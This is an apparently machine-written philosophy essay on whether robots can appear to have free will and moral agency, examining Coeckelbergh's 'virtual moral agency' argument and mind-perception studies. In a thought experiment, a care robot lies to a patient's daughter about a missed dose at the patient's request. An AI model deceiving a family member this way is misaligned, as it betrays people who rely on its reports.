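# Can a Robot Appear to Have Free Will and Moral Imagination?

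## Agency, moral agency and judging by appearances

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether a machine could be a moral agent, something that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly hold responsible. Most of that argument concerns what machines really are, and in particular whether they could have minds. In 2009 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed looking instead at how machines appear to the people who deal with them. Under this proposal, people could treat a robot as a moral agent of a kind, whatever went on inside it, if it seemed to have free will (the capacity to choose between courses of action and control what one does), to know right from wrong and to use moral imagination. Moral imagination here means foreseeing what one's actions would lead to, thinking up new options, improvising and putting oneself in another's place. Coeckelbergh doubted that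 anyone would build such a robot soon, if ever. The proposal is a reply to an older, more demanding account of moral agency, which starts from the plain notion of an agent.

### Agents and moral agents

An agent is a being that can act. Philosophers usually mean something narrower by "act" than the loose sense in which everything acts on something, as acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents as standard a view that ties action to intention and goes back, in its modern form, to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Roughly, a person acts intentionally when their own beliefs, desires or intentions cause a movement in the right way. Someone who flips a switch to light a room has acted. If the light also alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also an action, though unintended, because it came from something the person meant to do.

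A plant grows leaves, but not because of any belief or desire, so it is not an agent. Most people would call a cat stalking a bird an agent, since it apparently wants the bird and picks its route by what it sees. (Davidson would have disagreed, because he held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.) A speed bump is a harder case because it makes drivers slow down, much as a police officer at the roadside might, yet has no mental states. One can say that a road engineer "delegated" an intention to the bump, but the intention is still the engineer's. On Brey's (2014) view, artefacts play important moral roles without being moral agents.

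Some philosophers count even bacteria as minimal agents. Christophe Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a talk in which the philosopher Jeff Sebo divided agency into three levels. Minimal agency requires only goal-directed behaviour and some independence in adapting to the surroundings. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. The cat plausibly has intentional agency, and adult humans have rational agency. Sebo connects responsibility with both of these levels.

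An adult human is normally a moral agent as well. Other people expect an adult to meet moral standards and demand an explanation for any failure. Nobody seriously expects this of the cat, though its owner may scold it over the bird. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) uses toddlers to separate agency from moral agency. Toddlers plainly act, but they are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Semler also points out that philosophers use the term "moral agent" loosely. Some mean a being with moral duties, some a being that handles moral matters competently, and some a being open to praise and blame. A being could have some of these features without the rest. Responsibility matters most for Coeckelbergh's argument.

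### The standard account

Kenneth Himma writes in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that philosophers have generally taken moral agency to require two capacities, which together are enough for it.

One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. This requires at least that the agent, and not something else, be the direct cause of what the agent does. In Himma's example, A injects B with a drug that causes anger B cannot resist. If B then punches someone, B has not freely chosen to do so.

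The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into several abilities. A moral agent needs concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must notice which facts make a principle relevant, as when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger. It must also apply the rules correctly to plain cases. For example, anyone who understands the rule against murder can see that it forbids setting fire to a person. Himma adds that this is why we do not punish people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do.

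Himma argues that both capacities presuppose consciousness, although neither is defined in terms of it. Free choice involves deliberation, which on this view requires consciousness. Accountability requires it too, because praise and censure are rational responses only to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. It would therefore be irrational to censure an unfeeling computer, however sophisticated its computations. Whether a machine could be a moral agent then depends on whether it could be conscious.

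Later writers have disagreed mainly about this last step. Carissa Véliz (2021) defends it in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no inner experience. Véliz argues that algorithms, which also feel nothing, are not moral agents. Semler disagrees. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, yet a traveller acts on that belief by packing a passport for Zurich. In the same way, Semler argues, an entity with no experiences could know that pain is bad for those who feel it, treat this as a reason against causing pain, and change its plans accordingly. Praise could not make such an agent happy, but the agent could still deserve it. Semler's argument seems stronger here, because Himma's point about pride and shame shows only that some of our responses to wrongdoing would be futile with an unfeeling machine,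 not that the machine could not have done wrong.

Coeckelbergh objected to the standard account for a different reason. He argued that knowing and applying principles is only part of morality, and that people also need moral imagination to work out what to do. But adding imagination to the requirements makes it no easier to decide whether a given robot qualifies as a moral agent, because imagining, like deliberating, goes on in a mind.

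### The problem of other minds

Nobody can observe a mind other than their own. A patient with toothache feels the pain directly, while the dentist has to infer it from the patient's groans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes this asymmetry as one source of the old puzzle of how anyone knows that other beings have thoughts and feelings. A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not help, because a telepath who came to share the patient's ache would be feeling their own ache, not the patient's.

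One traditional answer is an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in the nineteenth century. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so presumably they have feelings too. Critics replied that this generalises from a single case and that no one could ever check the conclusion. Alec Hyslop has tried to defend the argument by basing it on physical causes. If certain states of my body produce certain feelings, similar states of a similar body should produce similar feelings. This supports the belief that other people have feelings, but not that a robot does, because a robot's circuits are not much like a nervous system. The more the argument relies on bodily similarity, the less it can support the claim that a machine has a mind.

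Many philosophers now prefer to argue for the existence of other minds from the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what instruments register, and by the same reasoning minds explain what other people do. Robert Pargetter claimed as an advantage of this argument that it can extend to creatures whose behaviour differs from ours. But a robot's behaviour may be much weaker evidence of a mind than a person's, even if it is just as lifelike, because it has a competing explanation that doesn't apply to people. Engineers built the robot to behave this way, or trained it on text written by people who do have minds.

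The encyclopedia also distinguishes "thin" from "thick" doubt about other minds. Thin doubt is the everyday kind, about what somebody is thinking or feeling, such as whether a friend is annoyed. Thick doubt is about whether somebody has a mind at all. Only philosophers raise thick doubt about other people, and they set it aside in everyday life, but it is the obvious doubt to have about a robot. The standard account is therefore hardest to apply to robots, where people would most like guidance. Coeckelbergh imagined an artificially intelligent robot that commits mass murder. On the standard account, no one could ascribe responsibility to the robot without proof of its mental states, even if it had them.

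### Judging by how things appear

Alan Turing (1950) faced a version of this difficulty when he defended the idea that machines might think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had insisted that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, in its extreme form, this view meant the only way to be sure that anything thinks, including a person, is to be that thing. People avoid endless argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks." Turing then imagined an examiner asking the machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day when a winter's day would scan as well. If the machine kept answering such questions sensibly, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the performance an easy contrivance.

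Coeckelbergh in effect extends Turing's convention from thinking to morality. Coeckelbergh observes that in ordinary life people presume that others are free and answerable, without investigating whether a colleague is a zombie or a spouse is a robot. Anyone who often did investigate would seem mad. People go by what others do and say, helped by their capacity to imagine being in the other person's place.

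Courts also ask jurors to infer states of mind from outward evidence. In the Massachusetts courts' *Intent* (2009), a model instruction for criminal juries, the judge tells jurors that it is "obviously impossible to look directly into a person's mind." The judge says they may consider the defendant's actions and words and all the surrounding circumstances, and reminds them that they often judge states of mind from actions in everyday life. New Jersey Courts give similar instructions, adding that the prosecution need not produce a witness who heard the accused state a purpose.

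These instructions support Coeckelbergh's description of how people judge, but they don't go as far as his conclusion. A Massachusetts juror must still decide what the defendant actually intended, and treats appearance as evidence of that intention. Coeckelbergh holds that appearance is enough for judging humans and should therefore be enough for judging robots. Other philosophers have objected to this argument.

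Coeckelbergh's terms for what people ascribe in this way all carry the word "virtual":

- Virtual agency is agency that people ascribe to something because it appears to act from mental states, whether or not it has any.
- Virtual moral agency is the same for moral agency. The thing appears free, aware of right and wrong, and morally imaginative.
- Virtual responsibility is the responsibility that people ascribe on the strength of virtual moral agency.

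A cat that seems to want its dinner has virtual agency but not virtual moral agency, since hardly anyone takes it to be weighing right against wrong. A stranger who hands in a lost wallet, explaining that the owner must be frantic, has both, as do most adults most of the time. Coeckelbergh applies the terms to people as well as machines, and expects people to use them carefully. A juror who reconstructs the scene of a crime and imagines it from both the accused's and the victim's side judges by appearances better than one who relies on a dislike of the defendant's face. People should also ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features that something appears to have.

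Coeckelbergh keeps the full human ideal of a free, self-conscious and imaginative agent and asks only that the robot appear to match it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders instead relaxed the definition of a moral agent. In 2004 they proposed that a system could count as one if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can alter the rules by which it changes. A fairly modest program might qualify by that measure, although Floridi and Sanders did not hold such a program morally responsible. Coeckelbergh's approach doesn't require designers to build a real mind, but creating the appearance of one is still very demanding.

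The word "virtual" can mislead, because in everyday English it often means "not real". Coeckelbergh explains it by a comparison with the theatre. A good actor appears to have the character's desires, beliefs and emotions, and the audience does not ask whether the actor has them too. Suppose an actor playing a bereaved father has lost his own child that month. The grief the audience sees may be real, while an understudy's may be pure technique, and if both are good enough the audience cannot tell the difference. "Virtual" describes what the audience sees in both cases and leaves open what the actor feels. Likewise, a human defendant can have virtual responsibility and also be responsible in the full sense of the standard account.

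The comparison with theatre is limited because audiences know they are watching a play and do not hold the actor playing Macbeth responsible for murder, whereas people who blame a neighbour believe the neighbour meant to do it. The theatre illustrates what "virtual" means, but it is poor evidence that appearance is enough for blame. Coeckelbergh does not treat social life as a game, though. The roles people give animals largely determine whether they are pampered or used as raw material, and designers choose the role a robot appears to play.

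### What counts as a robot

If appearance is what matters, a robot does not need a body. Besides obvious cases such as humanoid machines, robot pets and military robots, Coeckelbergh included characters in virtual worlds controlled by software rather than human players. Hardly anyone thinks such a character has a mind, but players immersed in the world may well hold it responsible for what it does to them.

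The same reasoning applies to the systems that AI researchers now call agents. Facal reports that, in its usual technical sense, the term means a system that carries out goal-directed tasks using outside tools, reasoning processes and up-to-date information. Many of these systems run on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce language, and people interact with them by talking to them. Facal describes a symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO in May 2026, where the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel noted that people in many settings have trouble telling a language model from a human correspondent. A spam filter may run on similar technology, but it is not a robot in this sense because nobody interacts with it as if it were a person.

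Calling these systems "agents" does not show that they are agents in the philosophical sense. Anandi Hattiangadi told the same symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Hattiangadi was more immediately worried that people will increasingly treat them as agents anyway. In Coeckelbergh's terms, Hattiangadi is predicting that the models will have virtual agency, which they could have even if Hattiangadi is right about their inner workings.

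## The 2009 argument that a robot will seem minded but not morally free

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, expected the robots of the near future to be in much the same position as the cat that seems to want its dinner. People would take them to have beliefs and desires, but would not take them to be choosing between right and wrong. The argument for this fits into one paragraph, and in a slightly tidied order it has six steps:

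1. Some robots, now or soon, will appear to act from mental states. They will have virtual agency.
2. If a robot appears to have a mental state, that state will not seem to have come about freely.
3. A robot that does not seem free will not seem to apply the moral law or use moral imagination either.
4. So a robot can have virtual agency without virtual moral agency.
5. Nobody is likely to build a robot that does seem free and imaginative, either soon or ever.
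6. Until somebody does, people should blame users and designers for the harm robots cause, and it is up to those users and designers to show that they were not responsible.

Coeckelbergh does not number the steps, and gives the fourth only as a remark that virtual moral agency "is a different matter". He puts "the moral law" in quotation marks and does not define it, but his bibliography includes a translation of Kant's *Groundwork* with that title. For Kant, the moral law binds every rational agent and requires each to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow.

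### A care robot and a missed dose

A care robot works in the home of a woman in her late seventies. It gives the woman her tablets, records what she takes, and talks to her and her daughter, who phones most evenings. The woman is competent in the medical sense, meaning she can understand her treatment and make her own decisions about it. One night she falls asleep early and misses a blood pressure tablet. In the morning she asks the robot to hide this from her daughter, who would worry and start talking about nursing homes again.

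Suppose the robot seems merely minded. It seems to know that the patient missed her tablet, to want her to stay well and to understand what she is asking. If the manufacturer lets patients control their own records, the robot agrees at once and tells the daughter that evening that her mother took everything. Asked later why it lied, it answers that the patient had changed a privacy setting. If the manufacturer doesn't give patients that control, the robot explains that it reports all missed doses to the family, and it reports this one. Either way, anyone who knows the robot's apparent beliefs and aims could predict what it does, but it does not seem to have made a decision that could have gone differently.

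A robot that seemed morally free would handle the request differently. It might first check that one missed tablet was harmless, and then seem undecided for a while. It might tell the patient that her tablets are her own business and it won't raise the matter, but that it won't lie if her daughter asks directly, because nobody could rely on carers who lied whenever a patient wanted them to. It might foresee the daughter counting the tablets on Sunday and no longer trusting her mother or the robot, and imagine being in the daughter's place, living two hours away and hearing only good news. It might then suggest something the patient had not thought of, such as mentioning the missed dose herself and asking the clinic whether she could take the tablet at dinner instead. If this went badly, the robot would give its reasons and admit that it could have acted otherwise.

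The two robots might still act the same way that evening and say nothing to the daughter. She would be unable to tell them apart, but the patient could, because she heard how each robot responded to her request.

### How firmly Coeckelbergh holds the argument

Coeckelbergh asserts little of this outright. Step 1 begins with "Let us grant", step 2 with "One may take the view that", and step 5 with "it seems unlikely". The hedge on step 2 matters most because the claim about moral freedom starts there, and Coeckelbergh presents it only as a view someone could hold. A page earlier, he says more directly that to him "and most people", neither pets nor current robots appear as virtual moral agents, though he adds that this might change. He was reporting an impression of the robots of 2008, when he submitted the paper, and he cites no experiment on how people saw them.

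Other passages in the paper count against the argument. Coeckelbergh writes that people "already experience and treat some animals and perhaps some advanced robots as moral agents", which is close to the opposite of what he reports a page later. The software-controlled game characters that players hold responsible are also a problem. If virtual responsibility rests on virtual moral agency, either those characters already appear morally free to the players or the players are mistaken, and Coeckelbergh does not suggest that the players are mistaken.

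Coeckelbergh also disagreed with Himma, who had argued that engineers could not model free will until philosophers had worked out what it is. Coeckelbergh thought it was "exactly the other way around". Somebody first has to design artificial agents, or invent them in fiction, and some of these will appear to have free will. Philosophers can then watch how people treat them and revise the concept of free will, much as they would have to rethink love if people really began to love robots. This is an odd thing to expect of designers who are unlikely ever to succeed. Fiction offers a way out, because a novelist can describe a robot that seems free and that no engineer can build, but then nearly all the examples would have to come from fiction.

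### Whether the steps follow

Coeckelbergh gives no argument for step 2, but his summary of older theories of responsibility suggests one. On those theories, people control their inner states only if nobody else implanted them. The usual examples of someone who implants them are an evil demon and a mad scientist, and a robot's designer looks rather like the mad scientist. If the care robot wants its patient to stay well, it does so because someone at the manufacturer wanted it to.

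But this is a fact about the robot's history, which the patient cannot see by watching the robot. Under Coeckelbergh's approach, people should not look behind appearances in this way. In one of the paper's examples, dog owners treat a dog as if it had a will of its own, and they do so without first asking how breeders shaped its temperament. It is unclear why a robot's owner should be any stricter. One could instead defend step 2 by pointing to the stiff, repetitive behaviour of the robots of 2008, but that argument would apply only to those robots.

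Step 3 relies on the words "by extension". A Kantian could justify the inference, since Kant held that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. But Kant's thesis is about what agents are, so it doesn't show that people who see no freedom in something will see no morality in it either. The standard account also lists free choice separately from knowing right from wrong, which would be unnecessary if knowing right from wrong required free choice. Semler likewise counts responsiveness to moral reasons as a separate capacity.

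In everyday cases, too, a person can seem constrained without seeming to lack moral imagination. Suppose a human nurse took the robot's place and her employer required her to report every missed dose. She might understand why the patient wants privacy, picture the argument that will follow, and still report the dose because she cannot afford to lose her job. A care robot with locked settings could give a similar impression if it apologised and described what it would rather have done. A defender of step 3 might answer that the nurse, unlike the robot, still seems free to resign. That would make the robot seem less free than the nurse, but it would not make the robot's grasp of the patient's position less apparent.

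Step 4 follows from the first two steps alone, because a robot that does not seem free fails one of the requirements for virtual moral agency. The weakness of step 3 still matters because Coeckelbergh wants responsibility to be proportionate to appearances. A robot that seems thoughtful but unfree might then deserve some responsibility, unlike one that seems neither thoughtful nor free, which would deserve none.

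The forecast in step 5 does not follow from step 4. Toddlers can walk before they can swim, but their parents can't infer from this when they will learn to swim, or whether they will. Step 2 doesn't help much either. If it covers every robot that anyone could build, a robot that seems free is impossible, and "unlikely" is too weak. If it covers only the robots that people had met by 2009, it isn't evidence about later ones. To support the forecast, Coeckelbergh would have to explain what makes machines seem unfree and why engineers will struggle to remove it.

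The forecast also has two parts, because Coeckelbergh doubts both that anyone will "ever" build such a robot and that anyone will build one "in the near future". A single free-seeming robot in 2060 would refute the first part but not the second. The state of engineering is good evidence about what will happen soon, but to doubt that it will ever happen, one needs a reason why no amount of engineering would be enough. On the standard account, one possible reason is that machines might be unable to be conscious. Coeckelbergh gave up that reason when he asked designers only for the appearance of moral agency.

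Step 6 holds users and designers responsible by default, unless they can show that they were not at fault. Coeckelbergh's reason is that users and designers are human and so appear responsible at first sight, while robots do not. But earlier in the paper he objected to tracing everything back to the designer, because tasks delegated to machines can always have unexpected outcomes. Suppose the care robot keeps quiet about the missed dose and this leads to harm that nobody could have foreseen. The manufacturer and the patient might both show that they were not at fault, leaving nobody to blame. That may be the right result for accidents, but Coeckelbergh set out to explain who is responsible when a machine's actions surprise everyone, and the default does not do that.

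### Whether knowing how a robot works changes how it appears

The patient and her daughter both know that a company built and programmed the care robot. Coeckelbergh does not say whether this knowledge counts as part of how the robot appears to them, and step 2 looks very different depending on the answer.

If a robot's appearance is only what it does and says, step 2 is a claim about behaviour, and designers could prove it wrong by building something like the second care robot. If appearance also includes what the observer believes about the robot, step 2 is easier to defend, because anyone who thinks that a programmed thing cannot choose will see no freedom in the robot, however well it performs. But virtual responsibility would then vary between observers. A pharmacist who spoke to the robot by phone and took it for a human carer might hold it fully responsible for hiding the dose, while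 the daughter, hearing the same words, might blame only the manufacturer.

Coeckelbergh discusses both kinds of observer without choosing between them. He expects that people who are one day "deceived" into taking a system for a human will consider it a moral agent and hold it responsible. People who know that a pet or a robot is not human may still see human features in it, which he finds acceptable if they keep their judgements in proportion. Neither passage covers the daughter, whose knowledge might destroy the impression. *Quipping Equipment*, a critical reply to Coeckelbergh's work on robots and chatbots, argues that the work has a similar ambiguity, since he seems to treat experience as "wholly contextual and in equal measure intrinsic".

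Some later work leans towards the broad reading. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini had compared computer interfaces to stage magic, where the magician's reality consists of sleight of hand and rigged devices, while in the spectators' reality the laws of nature seem to fail. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, applies the comparison to robots and talking software but rejects the sharp division between reality and illusion. On this view, designers and users create the performance together and share responsibility for it. A user who knows how the trick works is still taking part, so it would be strange to leave that knowledge out of the experience.

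Designers can also have a robot tell people that it is a machine. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, point out that OpenAI's chatbot corrects users who assume it is human, for instance by explaining that it cannot have opinions. A care robot that kept reminding its patient that it was only a machine would seem less free even on the narrow reading, because the reminders are part of what it says. A manufacturer could therefore, to some extent, make step 2 true or false by deciding what the robot says about itself.

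### Coeckelbergh's later position

In 2010 Coeckelbergh sounded more hopeful about the robot in step 5. He worried that robots that merely followed rules would be dangerous in the way psychopaths are, but suggested that future robots might learn to create the appearance of emotions and even of being fully moral. This is hard to reconcile with "ever", although it is compatible with "not soon". In an interview with Höller (2021) in *The Price of Freedom*, he was sceptical again, doubting that there would ever be human-like machines. He was discussing general intelligence, though, and a robot might fall well short of that while still seeming to make free decisions about one patient's tablets.

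Coeckelbergh's writing has changed more on whether appearance is enough for responsibility. In 2009, he wrote that people should ascribe responsibility to a robot that exhibits the right capacities "regardless of whether the robot really has these capacities". In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), he cites the 2009 paper for the point that advanced AI may give the appearance of being a responsible agent, but he then assumes that AI has neither freedom nor consciousness and therefore cannot be responsible.

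This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Coeckelbergh makes the assumption so that he can turn to other questions. He leaves open whether AI lacks free will for metaphysical reasons or by social convention. If it is only a convention, it could change once enough people came to see robots as free, and the 2009 view would be worth considering again. Meanwhile the blame falls on humans, as in step 6, but he now stresses how hard it can be to say which ones. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, those possibly to blame included the software developers, the car maker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator.

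Coeckelbergh and Gunkel go on to question the distinction between appearance and reality itself. Some people dismiss ChatGPT as less than it appears to be, and others take its fluent answers as signs of a real mind. They argue that both groups assume we must find out what the system really is before deciding how to treat it. Like Nietzsche, they hold that simply preferring appearance to reality doesn't help, because it leaves the opposition between them in place. The criticism fits the 2009 argument rather well, since Coeckelbergh kept the opposition there and told people to go by appearance. Without that opposition, "virtual" moral agency has no real moral agency to contrast with. Step 2 could survive only as a plainer prediction, that people will not deal with robots as they deal with free agents.

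A robot that seems minded but not morally free is also hard to classify. In 2009 Coeckelbergh called such machines "quasi-social entities", and his later work on how people talk about robots used the related idea of a "quasi-other". In *Response*, a reply to commentators on that later work, Coeckelbergh (2022) considers whether to keep this "dangerously indeterminate" notion.

Coeckelbergh has since co-written a paper that gives appearance much less weight. *Against AI Welfare* (Dorsch et al., 2025) argues that empirically identifiable features should determine what is entitled to care, and that living beings should come before AI. The proposal concerns what people owe to machines, so someone could accept it and still judge blame by appearances. That combination would be slightly uncomfortable, since a robot could then be answerable to people who owed it no care.

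None of this is a new defence of the forecast. On Coeckelbergh's list of *journal articles*, which runs to 2026, no title after 2009 mentions virtual moral agency, and recent ones deal mostly with democracy and political power. Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, interviewed him for the Belgian magazine *Knack* about the influence of technology companies. Coeckelbergh said that technology is the result of human choices rather than a force of nature, and objected that a few billionaires largely decide what the future looks like. This still holds humans responsible, as step 6 did, but for a different reason. In 2009 the reason was that robots did not yet look like moral agents, so a more convincing robot could have taken some of the blame. If humans are responsible because they choose what to build, a more convincing robot would not reduce their responsibility.

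## When a robot seems to act from beliefs and aims

Coeckelbergh offered no evidence for step 1, that some robots appear to act from mental states, or soon will. Psychologists have since gathered a good deal of evidence, and much of their work starts from a philosopher's question about chess.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. A player who knew the program could work through its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. A player with endless patience could trace what happens in the circuits, which is the physical stance. In practice neither would help, because even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to follow. The player would do better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the most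 sensible move. This is the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting what a thing does by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice. The method sometimes fails, as when a flaw in the chess program makes it throw away its queen. It can also be pointless. One can say that a thermostat wants a warmer room and knows the temperature has dropped, but Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, point out that this predicts nothing that a plain description of the thermostat wouldn't.

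Dennett thought it misguided to keep asking whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because the intentional stance requires only that ascribing beliefs to it helps predict its moves. He added that people take this stance whether or not the computer is conscious and whatever its place "in the community of moral agents". This is compatible with Coeckelbergh's position, since he wanted virtual agency without virtual moral agency. A player can treat the computer as wanting to win without thinking that it would be ashamed to cheat.

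But Dennett's stance is a strategy that people can take up or drop. A repairman drops it when he stops asking what the computer wants and looks for a loose wire. Coeckelbergh was describing something slightly different. He was interested in how a robot appears to people, which they may not be able to choose.

### Shorthand, response and belief

The woman with the care robot might tell her daughter, "It thinks I'm still asleep." She may mean only that the robot has not registered her getting up. People often use mental words as shorthand. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can say a car or a clock has "a mind of its own" while understanding that a real mind might need a brain.

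She might also creep past the robot so that it won't find out she is up, and feel caught when it turns to look at her. She is then responding to it as she would to somebody with a mind, whether or not she believes it has one. A person can feel caught by a robot while insisting that it has no thoughts. Thellman and Ziemke cite evidence that people may ascribe a mind to a robot when asked to describe its behaviour, then deny that it has one when asked directly.

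For a robot to have virtual agency in Coeckelbergh's sense, people must respond to it as if it had beliefs and aims. Describing it that way as shorthand is not enough, since a thermostat would then qualify, and he wanted to distinguish robots from mere things such as speed bumps. But people need not believe that the robot really has beliefs and aims, as his example of software-controlled game characters shows.

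Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, disputes that people can ascribe mental states while staying neutral about whether those states exist. Datteri argues that ascribing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Someone who assumes the belief only to make a prediction is accepting a premise for the sake of argument, which is a different and more deliberate act. If Datteri is right, Coeckelbergh should not say that people "ascribe" agency to things they consider mindless.

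He could give up the word without losing much. He needs the robot to appear to act from mental states, and something can appear true to a person who doesn't believe it. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them, even though that person neither believes that the lines differ nor assumes it for the sake of argument.

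### Planning and feeling

A mind includes more than beliefs and aims, and people attribute some mental capacities to machines more readily than others. The main evidence comes from research on mind perception, the study of how people attribute such capacities to other beings and to things. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) surveyed 2,399 people online about 13 characters, including an infant, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Participants compared pairs of characters on one of 18 capacities, judging, for example, which was better able to feel fear.

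The answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, pain and joy, while agency covers planning, memory, thought and self-control. According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), the robot scored moderately on agency, between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and about the same as a dead person on experience.

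"Agency" in this research is a matter of degree and differs somewhat from what philosophers mean by the term. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* groups desire with rage and embarrassment under experience. A robot with high agency and almost no experience might therefore seem to pursue a goal without seeming to long for it. That is enough for step 1 if a goal counts as a desire in the thin sense in which the chess computer wants to win.

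The agency dimension also includes morality. If people tend to see planning and morality together, a robot that seems to plan might also seem somewhat moral. The gap between virtual agency and virtual moral agency would then be narrower than Coeckelbergh supposed. But a pattern across 13 characters, most of them human or animal, is weak evidence about any particular robot.

Ladak and colleagues compared many more machines, using 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. They showed each of 975 American adults pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of these. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each one could plan and work towards goals, control itself, and feel pain and pleasure.

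Every AI system scored above the inanimate objects for agency, though none scored very high. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest among them and roughly matched the lowest-rated animal. Ladak and colleagues identify that animal as an ant in one place and a chicken in another. For experience, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock, and even Jennie, a robot dog, scored far below the ant.

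The participants also rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla self-driving car scored highest among the AI systems, about the same as a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored relatively low. This supports Coeckelbergh's view that seeming to plan and seeming morally answerable are different matters, but not his expectation that machines would strongly appear to plan and not seem morally answerable at all. Perhaps people were thinking about how the machines could hurt them, since a car can run somebody over and a board-game player can't.

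People in other surveys have credited ChatGPT with more of a mind. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for states to do with intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, and 12 for states to do with experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and other robots for thinking, but below adults.

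This is hard to reconcile with agency ratings that put machines barely level with an ant. The difference probably comes partly from the questions asked. Ladak and colleagues measured agency only by goals and self-control, while the intelligence ratings also covered memory and communication, which are strengths of chatbots. People may have thought that ChatGPT knew a great deal without thinking that it had any aims. That would be a problem for step 1, because acting from mental states requires an aim as well as information. Newer systems that spend hours working towards a goal could well make a different impression.

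Colombatto and colleagues also tested how people acted on these impressions. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. When the two answers conflicted, they switched 58% of the time. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, and those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. So people seem to act on how much a system appears to know rather than how much it appears to feel. But following a machine's advice doesn't have to involve treating it as a mind, since drivers follow satnavs and few of them respond to a satnav that way.

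### One robot behaving in two ways

A robot with a face might seem to have a mind just because of its looks. Experiments with iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, can test this because researchers can change its behavior while keeping its body the same.

The study *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* developed a questionnaire of 34 illustrated scenes. Each scene shows the humanoid robot iCub doing something and comes with two explanations, one mechanical and one in terms of mental states. People move a slider towards the explanation they prefer, and the score runs from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

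In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment run in Italy and repeated in Singapore. Participants answered half of the questionnaire, sat beside iCub to watch three short documentary clips, and then answered the other half. For some participants, iCub said hello, asked their name, looked them in the eye and reacted to the clips with sadness, awe or happiness, in an actor's recorded voice. For others, it talked about calibrating itself, made repetitive movements and beeped.

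| Place and behaviour | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy, machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore, human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore, machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Only the human-like behaviour made a significant difference, so looks alone cannot explain the change. The change was modest, and in Singapore the average stayed slightly on the mechanical side of the scale, although the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. The human-like version combined conversation, eye contact and emotion, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Emotion may not be essential, since Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022), in *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub*, found that people were more likely to see iCub as intentional after sharing a target-tracking task with it.

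A hidden experimenter operated iCub during the greeting. This makes no difference to how the robot appeared, but it means the experiment shows what people can make a robot seem to be, not what a robot could do by itself.

People who move a slider towards a mental explanation could also be using it as shorthand. Marchesi and colleagues report a reaction-time experiment that comes closer to measuring how people respond to a robot. iCub turned its head towards one of two screens, and participants then identified a letter that appeared on one of them. The robot looked at the wrong screen half the time, so its gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear. People were still faster when the letter appeared where iCub was looking, and the advantage was larger if the robot had first made eye contact. The advantage was about 14 milliseconds with eye contact and 5 without in Italy, and 17 and 11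 in Singapore. Even if any turning object draws the eye, that would not explain why eye contact increased the advantage.

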